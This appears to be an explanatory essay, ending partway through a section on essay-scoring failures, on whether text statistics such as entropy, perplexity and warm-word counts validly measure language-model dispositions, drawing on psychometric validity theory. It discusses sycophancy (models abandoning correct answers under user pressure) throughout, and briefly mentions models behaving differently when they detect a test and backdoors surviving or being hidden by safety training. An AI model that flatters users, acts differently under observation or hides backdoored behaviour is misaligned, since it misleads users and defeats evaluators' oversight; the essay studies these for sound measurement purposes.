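# Construct validity of text statistics as indicators of language-model dispositions

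## What text statistics measure and what dispositions are

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People who evaluate these models often want to know about traits, such as whether a model is confident or flatters its users. Nobody can observe such a trait directly, so evaluators measure features of the model's text, which is easy to collect. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the trait. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and it applies to a number computed from a chatbot's answers as much as to a score on a personality test.

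An evaluator who finds low entropy and many words like "great" and "happy" in a few hundred chatbot answers can't conclude from these alone that the model is confident and sycophantic. Low entropy here means that the model put nearly all its probability on one or two tokens at most steps. Sycophancy is siding with or flattering a user at the expense of what the model otherwise treats as correct. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies, "Great question! Happy to help. It's Canberra." The wording is predictable and the tone is warm, but the user offered no opinion for the model to side with, and a good part of the predictability comes from the stock opening.

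Published papers often treat predictable text as a sign of confidence. In *TokenBuncher* (2026), a paper on protecting models against harmful retraining, Feng, Wang and colleagues write that low entropy signals "strong model confidence". *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) interprets low perplexity the same way. This interpretation matters little for the defense in *TokenBuncher*, which needs entropy only as a measure of how much a model's responses vary, and entropy measures that by definition. But the evaluator in the example needs predictable text to indicate confidence.

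Low entropy and warm wording are both surface text statistics, which are numbers computed from a model's text or its token probabilities without interpreting what the text does. Some require only the text, others require a second model to score it, and others require the token probabilities from the model that wrote it.

### Counts from the text alone

The simplest statistics are the length of an answer, the number of hedges ("perhaps", "I think") and the number of matches to a keyword list. Many researchers use ready-made lists. The best-known collection, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), had 73 lists in its 2007 version, with over 2,300 words under headings such as positive emotion, anger and tentativeness.

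A sentiment score works from lists like these. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, give the basic version, which adds up the positive words and the negative words separately:

$$f^+ = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{positive list}} \theta^+_w \,\text{count}(w) \qquad f^- = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{negative list}} \theta^-_w \,\text{count}(w)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of a word, which is 1 in the simplest lists. The text counts as positive if $f^+/f^-$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, as negative if $f^-/f^+$ exceeds $\lambda$, and otherwise as neutral. "Excellent food and nice staff, but a terrible room" has two positive words and one negative word. With weights of 1, $f^+/f^-$ is 2, so the sentence counts as positive at a threshold of 1.5.

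The sentence "The plan is not bad" gets a negative score because "bad" is on the negative list and the other words, including "not", are on neither list. A reader would take the sentence as mild approval. The method fails here because it gives each word a fixed value regardless of the words around it.

Later tools partly correct for negation. VADER, a sentiment scorer included in the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, multiplies the value of a negated word by −0.74. It then converts the sum $s$ to a score between −1 and +1 by computing $s/\sqrt{s^2+15}$. Its word list gives "good" a value of +1.9 and "horrible" −2.5, so "not horrible" becomes +1.85. The final scores are 0.43 for "not horrible" and 0.44 for "good", though few people would call those two equal praise. The rule also checks only the three preceding words for a negation, so it misses the "not" in "I would not call the plan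 horrible".

Even a perfect sentiment score would not measure sycophancy. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a typology by the psychologist Klaus Scherer that classifies "warm" as an interpersonal stance, which a speaker takes toward one person in one exchange, and puts stable behavior tendencies in a separate category. Warm answers are evidence of the stance, but a speaker can be warm without being sycophantic, as when a nurse warmly tells a patient that he is wrong.

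### Likelihood under an outside scoring model

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Take a text of three tokens to which the scoring model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and perplexity is one over the product, brought down to a per-token figure by taking the cube root: the cube root of 64 is 4. On average the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens at each step. (The formula as printed in *Online Anti-sexist Speech* lacks the logarithm. On these numbers it would give about 0.75, and a perplexity can never be below 1.)

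The model that scores a text need not be the one that wrote it. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitate two poets and two politicians, then scored the originals and imitations with GPT-2 Large, a much older and smaller model. Perplexity was the most useful single feature for telling human from machine text. But perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text, so Alsadhan goes too far in arguing that an independent scorer captures the "intrinsic statistical complexity of the texts". In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) score the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with three simple models and get perplexities of 962, 170 and 109. The model with the lowest perplexity uses the most context, the two preceding words.

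Perplexity also depends on smaller choices about how it is computed. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores one text with one model, GPT-2 Large. The perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate chunks and 16.44 when the chunks overlap, which gives the model more context for each prediction. If two models split text into different tokens, their perplexities are not comparable.

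### Likelihood and entropy under the model that wrote the text

An evaluator with access to the writing model's own probabilities can compute the perplexity of an answer under that model, given the user's question. The same access allows a second statistic, token entropy, which covers every token that could have come next and not just the one that did:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

If the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be 0. The figure in the evaluator's report is the average entropy over the steps of an answer. Some papers use natural logarithms, as Feng and colleagues do, so they would report 1.5 bits as 1.04 nats. Entropy can also be calculated over the meanings of whole sampled answers, but that is a different quantity.

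Changing how the software picks tokens can change the perplexity of a model's answer without changing the model or its entropy. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three possible tokens at every step. If the software always picks the most likely token, every chosen token has probability 0.5 and the perplexity of the answer is 2. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the perplexity of a long answer will settle near 2.8.

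Comparisons within one model partly avoid this problem. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model the original and an altered version of a scientific abstract, and treats the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) measures perplexity token by token on pairs of nearly identical sentences. In both designs, the scoring model stays fixed and the texts barely differ, so a difference in score has fewer possible causes than a difference between two chatbots answering in their own words.

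### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions now hold. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. It follows, according to the entry, that no actual behavior is ever necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has.

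Words like "fragile" and "sycophantic" don't state the condition under which the disposition shows. Calling a model "sycophantic" might mean that it drops a correct answer when the user objects. The Canberra exchange provides no evidence about that, and neither would a thousand more like it, because the user did not object.

Philosophers have found cases in which the simple analysis fails. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls it "Simple indeed – but false". A fragile glass in packing material would not break if struck, yet it is still fragile; the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if a man who hates the sound stood by, ready to tear it up. A dead wire may be attached to a device that makes it live when touched, so that the test creates what it was meant to find. Chatbots offer rough counterparts. An operator's standing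 instruction to be blunt can mask a tendency to flatter. A model that agrees with a user who happens to be right produces the same words as a sycophantic one. The closest counterpart to the wire is a model that detects that a provocation is a test and therefore behaves differently.

A language model usually samples its answers, so the same question can get different replies. Its disposition to do M therefore has to be described by how often it does M. One transcript in which the user objected is only one sample from the distribution of possible replies. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) drew 20 responses per scenario.

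The prompt can also affect scores more than the model does. *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models judge one another's answers, tested five models under each of five instructions about what character to adopt. The instruction accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for 21%. The model's share is evidence that models have tendencies that persist across prompts, but an evaluator who samples under only one prompt will get results that depend heavily on that prompt.

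### Other ways to measure a disposition

A behavioral test deliberately creates the condition under which a disposition would show. The evaluator asks a question, asks it again with one thing changed (the user now insists on a wrong answer), and compares how often the model gives way. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that a model's psychological structure shows only under this kind of systematic variation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses prompts that push a model more or less strongly toward a trait. For most models and traits, the strength of the push correlated with the resulting behavior at 0.9 or higher. An exception was Llama 3.2, which stayed below neutral on ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about) even under prompts that encouraged it. However, behavioral tests cover only behavior within the test. *Functional Emotion Without Character*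 (2026) points to experiments in which backdoors (hidden behaviors that appear only on a trigger) survived safety training, and in which adversarial training could teach a model to hide the behavior instead of removing it.

Self-reports are easier to collect because the evaluator simply gives the model a personality questionnaire. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared such answers with behavior by turning questionnaire items into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice, then giving the scenarios to 25 models. Self-reports predicted the advice poorly. Models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended the impulsive option. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes part of what looks like a trait to a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of an item's content.

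An LLM judge is a second language model that reads an answer and labels it. Unlike a word count, it can take account of what the answer does, so it should interpret a phrase like "not bad" correctly. Its reliability depends on the question. In the advice study, the judge only had to decide which of two opposed actions a reply recommended, and it matched the researchers' own labels on all 100 replies they checked. Rating sycophancy from 1 to 10 is a much vaguer task, so that result doesn't show that a judge can do it reliably.

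Linear probes use a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, instead of the text itself. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. If the classifier works on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use that information.

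Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activation space affects its behavior. The researcher takes a direction, often one that a probe has found, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. If adding the direction increases flattery and subtracting it reduces flattery, the direction has some causal influence on flattery. A null result is harder to interpret because, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* notes, a disposition may be spread over many features rather than located in one.

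### Scoring an indicator

Most studies that compare such indicators report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three sycophantic answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on some indicator, and two ordinary answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The sycophantic answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how common the behavior is, which makes studies easier to compare. But when sycophantic answers are rare, most of the answers an indicator flags can be false alarms even if its AUROC is high.

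The figure also depends on the data used to produce it. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes a small add-on that took a model's last internal state as input. It scored 0.683 in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold back part of one dataset for testing, but 0.516 on fresh data.

A word-count baseline guards against a different mistake, crediting a probe with finding deception when it may have found only a difference in topic. The baseline is a classifier that uses word frequencies alone, often weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many of the texts. Jurafsky and Martin call the use of all the words as features "hard to beat" for classifying affect when there is plenty of training data and the test texts resemble it. Suppose the deceptive transcripts in a dataset are mostly about insider trading and the honest ones about geography.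 The baseline will then tell them apart mostly by the word "shares". If a probe reaches 0.95 on those transcripts and the baseline reaches 0.94, the probe's score is no evidence that it has found deception.

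## What it takes for a score to measure a trait

Psychologists have long faced the problem that a test can predict an outcome well while people still disagree about what it measures. Three accounts of how to settle such disagreements have been influential. They often lead to the same conclusion, but they differ on whether a statistic measures a trait if it predicts the trait without being caused by it. Many text statistics may be of this kind.

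### A network of expected results

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic statement of this idea. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but a tester who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over exams.

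Further results match the predictions of a theory of anxiety, but not those of a theory of ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers rate them, at 0.55 with how much their thinking suffers from painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, though a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

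Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws connecting the trait to observable things and to other traits. The laws can be statistical, such as "anxious people tend to sweat under threat". The network gives the trait its meaning, so people who use the same word but accept different networks can't share a validated test. If A takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and B includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades B that a test measures aggressiveness can persuade A that it doesn't. Similarly, two researchers couldn't share a count of warm words as a validated measure of "sycophancy" if one used the term for flattery and the other for dropping correct answers.

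The criterion, the measurement or outcome against which researchers check an indicator, also needs validating. Suppose researchers check a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. In Cronbach and Meehl's story, the psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the man straightened a desk blotter. The drawing test may be no less accurate than such ratings. A behavioral test of a chatbot likewise covers only a sample of its behavior, and a new indicator could in principle measure the trait better. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later found that thermometers were far more consistent than that sense.

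Under the network account, a failed prediction may mean that the test is bad, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed, so a determined researcher can always blame something other than the test. Cronbach and Meehl reply that anyone who changes the theory must test it again on new data, and that nobody can maintain a claim against repeated negative results. This is reasonable, but researchers must still judge for themselves when to give up the claim.

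### An argument for an interpretation and a use

The psychologist Samuel Messick shifted attention from the test to what people conclude from it. *Validity* (Messick, 1987) considers how evidence and consequences can each justify both the interpretation and the use of a test. On this view, "valid" describes an interpretation of the scores, so the same scores can support one claim but not another. Validity is also "a matter of degree, not all or none" (Messick, 1990, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*).

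Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure of writing down each step from the score to the conclusion and supporting each one with evidence. For example, an evaluator might count the warm words in 200 of a chatbot's answers, infer the count on other prompts, infer from that how often the chatbot gives way under pressure, and decide on that basis to delay its release. Good evidence that the count would be similar on other prompts doesn't show that it predicts how often the chatbot gives way.

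However, the procedure doesn't define sycophancy. As Freiesleben (2026) notes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical traits typically need a nomological network to support them. Freiesleben also objects that counting ethical and practical consequences toward validity makes it hard to tell where anyone has established validity.

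### The trait as the cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's results. Even a high correlation isn't enough. In one of Borsboom's examples, height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height.

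Correlations also depend on which objects are in the sample. A ruler's readings cannot correlate with length among rods of equal length, even though the ruler works. Similarly, if a set of chatbots all give way equally often, no statistic can correlate with giving way across that set, and the lack of correlation is not evidence against the statistic.

The causal claim requires only that differences in sycophancy, between chatbots or between versions of one chatbot, cause differences in scores. It does not require one chatbot's sycophancy to cause that chatbot's score, which would be an odd thing to say about a disposition.

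Borsboom also points out that good prediction and good measurement call for different kinds of test items. Items that measure one trait correlate with each other, so each new item adds little to a prediction. Selecting items purely for prediction favors ones that don't correlate, and these tend to measure different things. A classifier that predicts sycophancy from answer length, emoji and paragraph breaks could therefore become more accurate while becoming a worse measure of any one trait.

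### One statistic and three verdicts

In a hypothetical set of 60 chatbots, the number of exclamation marks per answer could correlate at 0.60 with how often a chatbot drops a correct answer when the user objects. This correlation could come entirely from training, because users rate both agreement and enthusiasm highly, and companies that train heavily on user ratings get both. If a company then trained its chatbot to keep correct answers when users object, the chatbot would still use as many exclamation marks as before.

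On the causal account, exclamation marks do not measure sycophancy, even if the two correlate at 0.99. For Messick and Kane, validity depends on the conclusion drawn from the score. Such a correlation would justify first testing the chatbots that use the most exclamation marks, but not concluding that deleting the marks would make a chatbot less sycophantic.

On the network account, whether a count is valid depends on how much of the network researchers have tested. If the theory predicts that sycophantic chatbots sound enthusiastic and researchers have only found that correlation, the count is valid for now. After the retraining experiment, it has failed a prediction, and "exposure to user ratings" becomes a better name for what it measures. Experiments therefore bring the network account and the causal account closer together. The two still disagree about what it means to call a test valid.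 Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct is "at best adopted", whereas Borsboom holds that the claim that a test measures a trait is true or false regardless of the evidence so far.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offers a practical check that works with any of these accounts. It recommends measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and looking at all the correlations together. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not.

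The matrix below uses invented data for 60 chatbots. The text statistics are the rate of warm words, meant to measure sycophancy, and the predictability of the text, meant to measure confidence. The behavioral test of sycophancy measures how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In the behavioral test of confidence, the chatbot can answer hard questions or pass, and it loses points for wrong answers. This test measures how often it chooses to answer.

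| | Warm words | Predictable text | Giving way | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm words (sycophancy, text) | (0.75) | | | |
| Predictable text (confidence, text) | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Giving way (sycophancy, behavior) | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.60) | |
| Answering (confidence, behavior) | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.20 | (0.70) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure the agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing in nearly the same way. An example is the correlation between warm-word rates on two comparable sets of prompts. The behavioral test of giving way has the lowest reliability, 0.60, so it is the noisiest of the four measures.

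The correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait are 0.30 for sycophancy and 0.15 for confidence. Campbell and Fiske first ask whether such correlations are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. With 60 chatbots, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.05 to 0.51, so sycophancy just passes. The 0.15 for confidence could easily be due to chance.

Next they compare each of these values with the cells in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. Warm words correlate at 0.05 with answering, and predictable text correlates at 0.25 with giving way. The 0.30 for sycophancy is higher than both, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from 0.25, so predictable text may well be as good a sign of sycophancy as warm words are. The result for confidence is worse, because predictable text correlates more strongly with giving way (0.25) than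 with the test of confidence (0.15).

The correlation of 0.55 between the two text statistics is the strongest evidence in the table against using warm words to measure sycophancy. Warm words correlate more with a measure of confidence taken from the same text than with the other measure of sycophancy, and a valid measure should show the reverse. Campbell and Fiske call this method variance, which is variation in scores that comes from how one measures and not from the trait. Stock openings, which are both warm and predictable, would produce it.

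The last check is whether the traits relate to each other in the same way under every method. The correlation between confidence and sycophancy is −0.20 in the behavioral tests and +0.55 in the text statistics. The negative correlation makes sense if chatbots that commit to answers also tend to defend them. An evaluator with only the text statistics would conclude that confident chatbots tend to be sycophantic, but the behavioral tests weakly suggest the opposite.

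Real matrices are often no better. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a study of rats, activity-wheel measures of hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting. The best data Campbell and Fiske found came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists who had lived together for six days. The trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness and at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness. For language models, researchers have published a real correlation table of this kind for evaluation awareness (telling a test from real use).

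When two measures of one trait disagree, the matrix can't show why. Both may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing, which is a real possibility for "confidence". Discriminant evidence applies only to the traits compared, so showing that a measure of sycophancy differs from a measure of confidence doesn't show that it differs from a measure of politeness.

Later researchers fitted statistical models that split scores into trait and method parts. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge on a solution, and specialists disagree about which one to fit. That paper keeps Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons but applies them to correlations between estimated traits, after a separate model has accounted for measurement error.

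### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error lowers correlations, so a weak correlation may mean that the measures are noisy and not that the traits are unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced a correction in 1904, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For warm words and giving way:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}} = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.45$$

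The corrected correlation of 0.45 estimates how strongly the two would correlate if the evaluator could measure both without random error. Quoting it as the validity of the warm-word count has three problems. First, the correction applies to every correlation in the matrix. It raises the 0.55 between the two text statistics to 0.71, and the 0.25 between predictable text and giving way to 0.36, so warm words look no more specific to sycophancy than before. Second, the correction does not remove method variance, which is not random. Third, someone judging a chatbot today has only the noisy scores, for which 0.30 is the right correlation.

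The correction can also produce impossible values. An observed correlation of 0.50, with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, gives a corrected correlation of 1.12, which is above the maximum of 1. In that case the reliability estimates are probably too low, or the two measures share errors that the formula assumes are independent.

Cronbach and Meehl also suggest using such numbers to put rough bounds on how much of a score reflects the trait. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Warm words share about 9% of their variance with giving way (0.30²) and about 30% with predictable text (0.55²). If predictable wording is no part of sycophancy, between 9% and 70% of the variance in warm words is due to sycophancy. One small matrix can only support a range about this wide, and the lower bound is tentative because the two measures might overlap on something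 irrelevant.

### Four premises behind a text statistic

Anyone who reads a trait off a surface text statistic relies on four premises:

1. The trait changes the text.
2. The statistic registers that change.
3. Nothing else moves the statistic as much.
4. The relation holds where the statistic is used.

To find out whether the trait changes the text, researchers need to change the trait and as little else as possible. They could train a copy of a chatbot to abandon correct answers under pressure, using examples with a neutral tone, and compare its answers with the original's. If neither careful readers nor a word-count baseline can tell the two apart on ordinary questions, those answers probably contain no difference for a statistic to measure. The difference might still be plain in conversations where the user objects. A correlation across existing chatbots is much weaker evidence, as the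 exclamation mark example showed.

Researchers can more easily check whether the statistic registers the change. People label a set of answers, for instance by whether the chatbot gave way, and the researcher computes how well the statistic separates the two groups. A statistic can fail this test even when the text has changed. For example, "You're right, it's Sydney" and "No, it's Canberra" are opposite reactions to a user's objection, but a count of warm words could give both a score of zero.

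Testing the claim that nothing else moves the statistic as much requires the reverse experiment, in which the model stays fixed while the topic, answer length, operator's instructions or the way the software picks tokens varies. If switching from tax questions to birthday messages changes the warm-word rate more than training the chatbot to give way does, the rate mostly measures topic. A very high correlation with something irrelevant is also a warning. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence-test item would be suspect if it correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, and a warm-word count that tracked answer length that closely should be suspect too.

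Using a text statistic to measure a trait assumes that the relation between them holds in the setting where the statistic is used. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance: the same score indicates the same level of the trait in different models, tasks or languages. Suppose two chatbots both give way in 20% of cases, but one uses three warm words per hundred and the other nine. A cutoff of five would flag only one of them. Evaluators can check for this problem by matching chatbots on the behavioral test and comparing their text scores, or by setting a cutoff on some models and trying it on others. Results from one model family in English are weak evidence about a new model answering in Japanese.

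A statistic that fails the first premise can still predict, but only through some outside link, such as the training on user ratings. The evaluator then needs good reason to think the next model will have the same link.

### Construct validity in language-model research

Most work that applies these ideas to language models concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and these problems undermined the resulting claims. Freiesleben cites the review as evidence that many benchmarks pick up abilities unrelated to the one in their name. Papers that infer a trait from a text statistic are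 unlikely to do better, because text statistics lack the right answers that benchmarks have.

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Borsboom's account requires the trait to exist inside the model, and research on models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane's approach gives too little help in defining a trait like reasoning. Freiesleben proposes that researchers first draw up the theoretical network, starting from an established theory of human abilities, then build tests for the narrow tasks in it and check whether scores across many models correlate as the theory predicts.

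Borsboom objects that hardly any psychological term has a network specific enough to pick out one trait, because too many traits would fit the description. Freiesleben answers that the networks psychologists use are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many things, while running another benchmark on the same model is easy. Freiesleben seems right that models are easier to test repeatedly, but more correlations across models won't separate two traits that always rise together.

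For dispositions, experiments may do better than Freiesleben's argument suggests. Researchers can train a model to give way less under pressure and see whether a statistic changes, without locating "sycophancy" inside the model. But Freiesleben has a good point about what such an experiment can show. Giving way under pressure and writing warmly are different behaviors, and one behavior does not generally cause another. If both change together, the training altered some underlying cause, and researchers may not know what it is.

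Model size also complicates correlations across models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined two existing ways of inferring capabilities from benchmark scores. The latent factor model, the standard tool for measuring human abilities, explains correlations between scores by a few hidden traits. Applied to language models, it tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects the number of parameters. The other approach uses scaling laws to predict performance from model size, but it ignores measurement error and overfits the observed benchmarks.

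Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. It assumes that size influences capabilities and that capabilities influence scores, with some error. It fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, better than the latent factor models did on measures that penalize complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

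The same thing could easily happen with text statistics. Return to the correlation of 0.30 between warm words and giving way, and suppose that larger chatbots use fewer warm words and also give way less, with both correlations at −0.50. The correlation that remains among chatbots of equal size is

$$\frac{0.30 - (-0.50)(-0.50)}{\sqrt{(1-0.25)(1-0.25)}} = \frac{0.05}{0.75} \approx 0.07$$

Nearly all of the warm-word count's apparent validity came from its correlation with model size, which an evaluator could often have looked up. The count adds almost nothing to that simpler measure, so psychometricians would say it has little incremental validity.

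### Whether human trait concepts apply to language models

These ideas come from the study of people, and some researchers, including Sühr, Dorner and colleagues in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), object to applying human tests to AI. Psychologists developed their tests on human populations, in which certain behaviors go together, and those behaviors may not go together in a language model. Kearns mentions studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted a model's performance, which would be strange in a person who could do the arithmetic. Freiesleben cites work suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, two abilities that usually go together in people. Models may also have read the test questions in training.

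Freiesleben replies that people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so researchers should start with a theory of human abilities, which they can revise as results come in. On this view, the odd pairing of reasoning and working memory shows that either the benchmarks are faulty or "reasoning" means something different for these models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Psychology also has no finished method for researchers to borrow. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers ever quantified construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

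For dispositions, a more direct reply is that they can be described without borrowing from human psychology. "Drops a correct answer in 40% of cases when the user objects" is such a description, and evaluators can test it directly. But calling the model sycophantic also suggests the rest of the human pattern, including the ingratiating tone. Sentiment scores and counts of warm words rely on that tone, so the objection is much stronger against text statistics than against the behavioral test. People who flatter may well tend to sound warm, but only measurements on models can show whether models that give way also sound warm.

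## Earlier text proxies that failed, and why

Testing companies were scoring student essays with simple text statistics decades before anyone applied such statistics to chatbots. The failures of four such statistics are well documented. In each case the first premise held, because the trait did change the text. AI-written prose is more predictable on average, for example, and better essays tend to be longer. The failures came from the other three premises. A count of warm words could fail in the same ways even if sycophantic chatbots do sound warm.

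### Low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship

Language models tend to write text that other language models predict well, so many early detectors of AI writing treated low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven popular detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set had 91 practice essays from a Chinese forum for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and the other had 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but only 5% of the American ones. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

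The two groups differ in age and topic as well as native language, so Liang and colleagues also changed the vocabulary directly. When they had ChatGPT revise the TOEFL essays to use words more like a native speaker's, the false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Limited vocabulary therefore probably explains most of the gap. The detectors also flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after an AI had edited them, which is the opposite of what a detector of AI writing should do. People who cheat could use similar rewording to avoid detection. After ChatGPT rewrote 31 of its own college admission essays in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

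Liang and colleagues studied 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings, so low perplexity is not just a sign of weak writing.

The fourth premise failed here because the relation between perplexity and authorship did not hold where people used it. A cutoff that worked for American schoolchildren wrongly flagged most people writing in their second language as having submitted machine-generated text.

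Perplexity still carries information about authorship. In Alsadhan's 2026 study of imitations, a classifier using eight features, of which perplexity mattered most, was about as accurate as a neural network given the full text. But the human authors were Whitman, Wordsworth, Trump and Obama, all native speakers, so the study can't show whether the bias against non-native speakers remains.

Some newer detectors no longer rely on raw perplexity. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle the sentences within each paragraph and measure how much the perplexity changes. Machine text has more uniform perplexity than human text before shuffling and more varied perplexity afterwards. The method computes a few numbers from the two perplexities, such as their difference and ratio, and checks whether each is more typical of human or machine text in the same domain, such as news or reviews.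 It then classifies the text by majority vote. La Cava and Tagarelli report false-positive rates up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods, in tests covering 18 languages.

Fitting a detector separately to each domain is a sensible response to the failure that Liang and colleagues found, but it requires labeled examples from the right population. A domain such as "student essays" could still include both native and non-native writers. Good results on Spanish or Russian text don't show how well the detector works on English written by Spanish or Russian speakers.

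### Essay scores that rewarded length and rare words

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, called the quality to be measured the "trin" and the variable that stands in for it the "prox". For example, the trin might be a student's choice of words, and the prox might be the share of the essay's words that aren't on a list of common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the field has changed little since. E-rater, a program by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores essays for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. It judged lexical complexity by the rarity and length of the words. It added up measures like this one, weighted to match human readers' scores as closely as possible.

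In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into pages of nonsense. One of its essays, which includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration," got a 6, the top mark. Perelman obtained e-rater scores for 38 BABEL essays through a GRE practice website. All 38 got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6.

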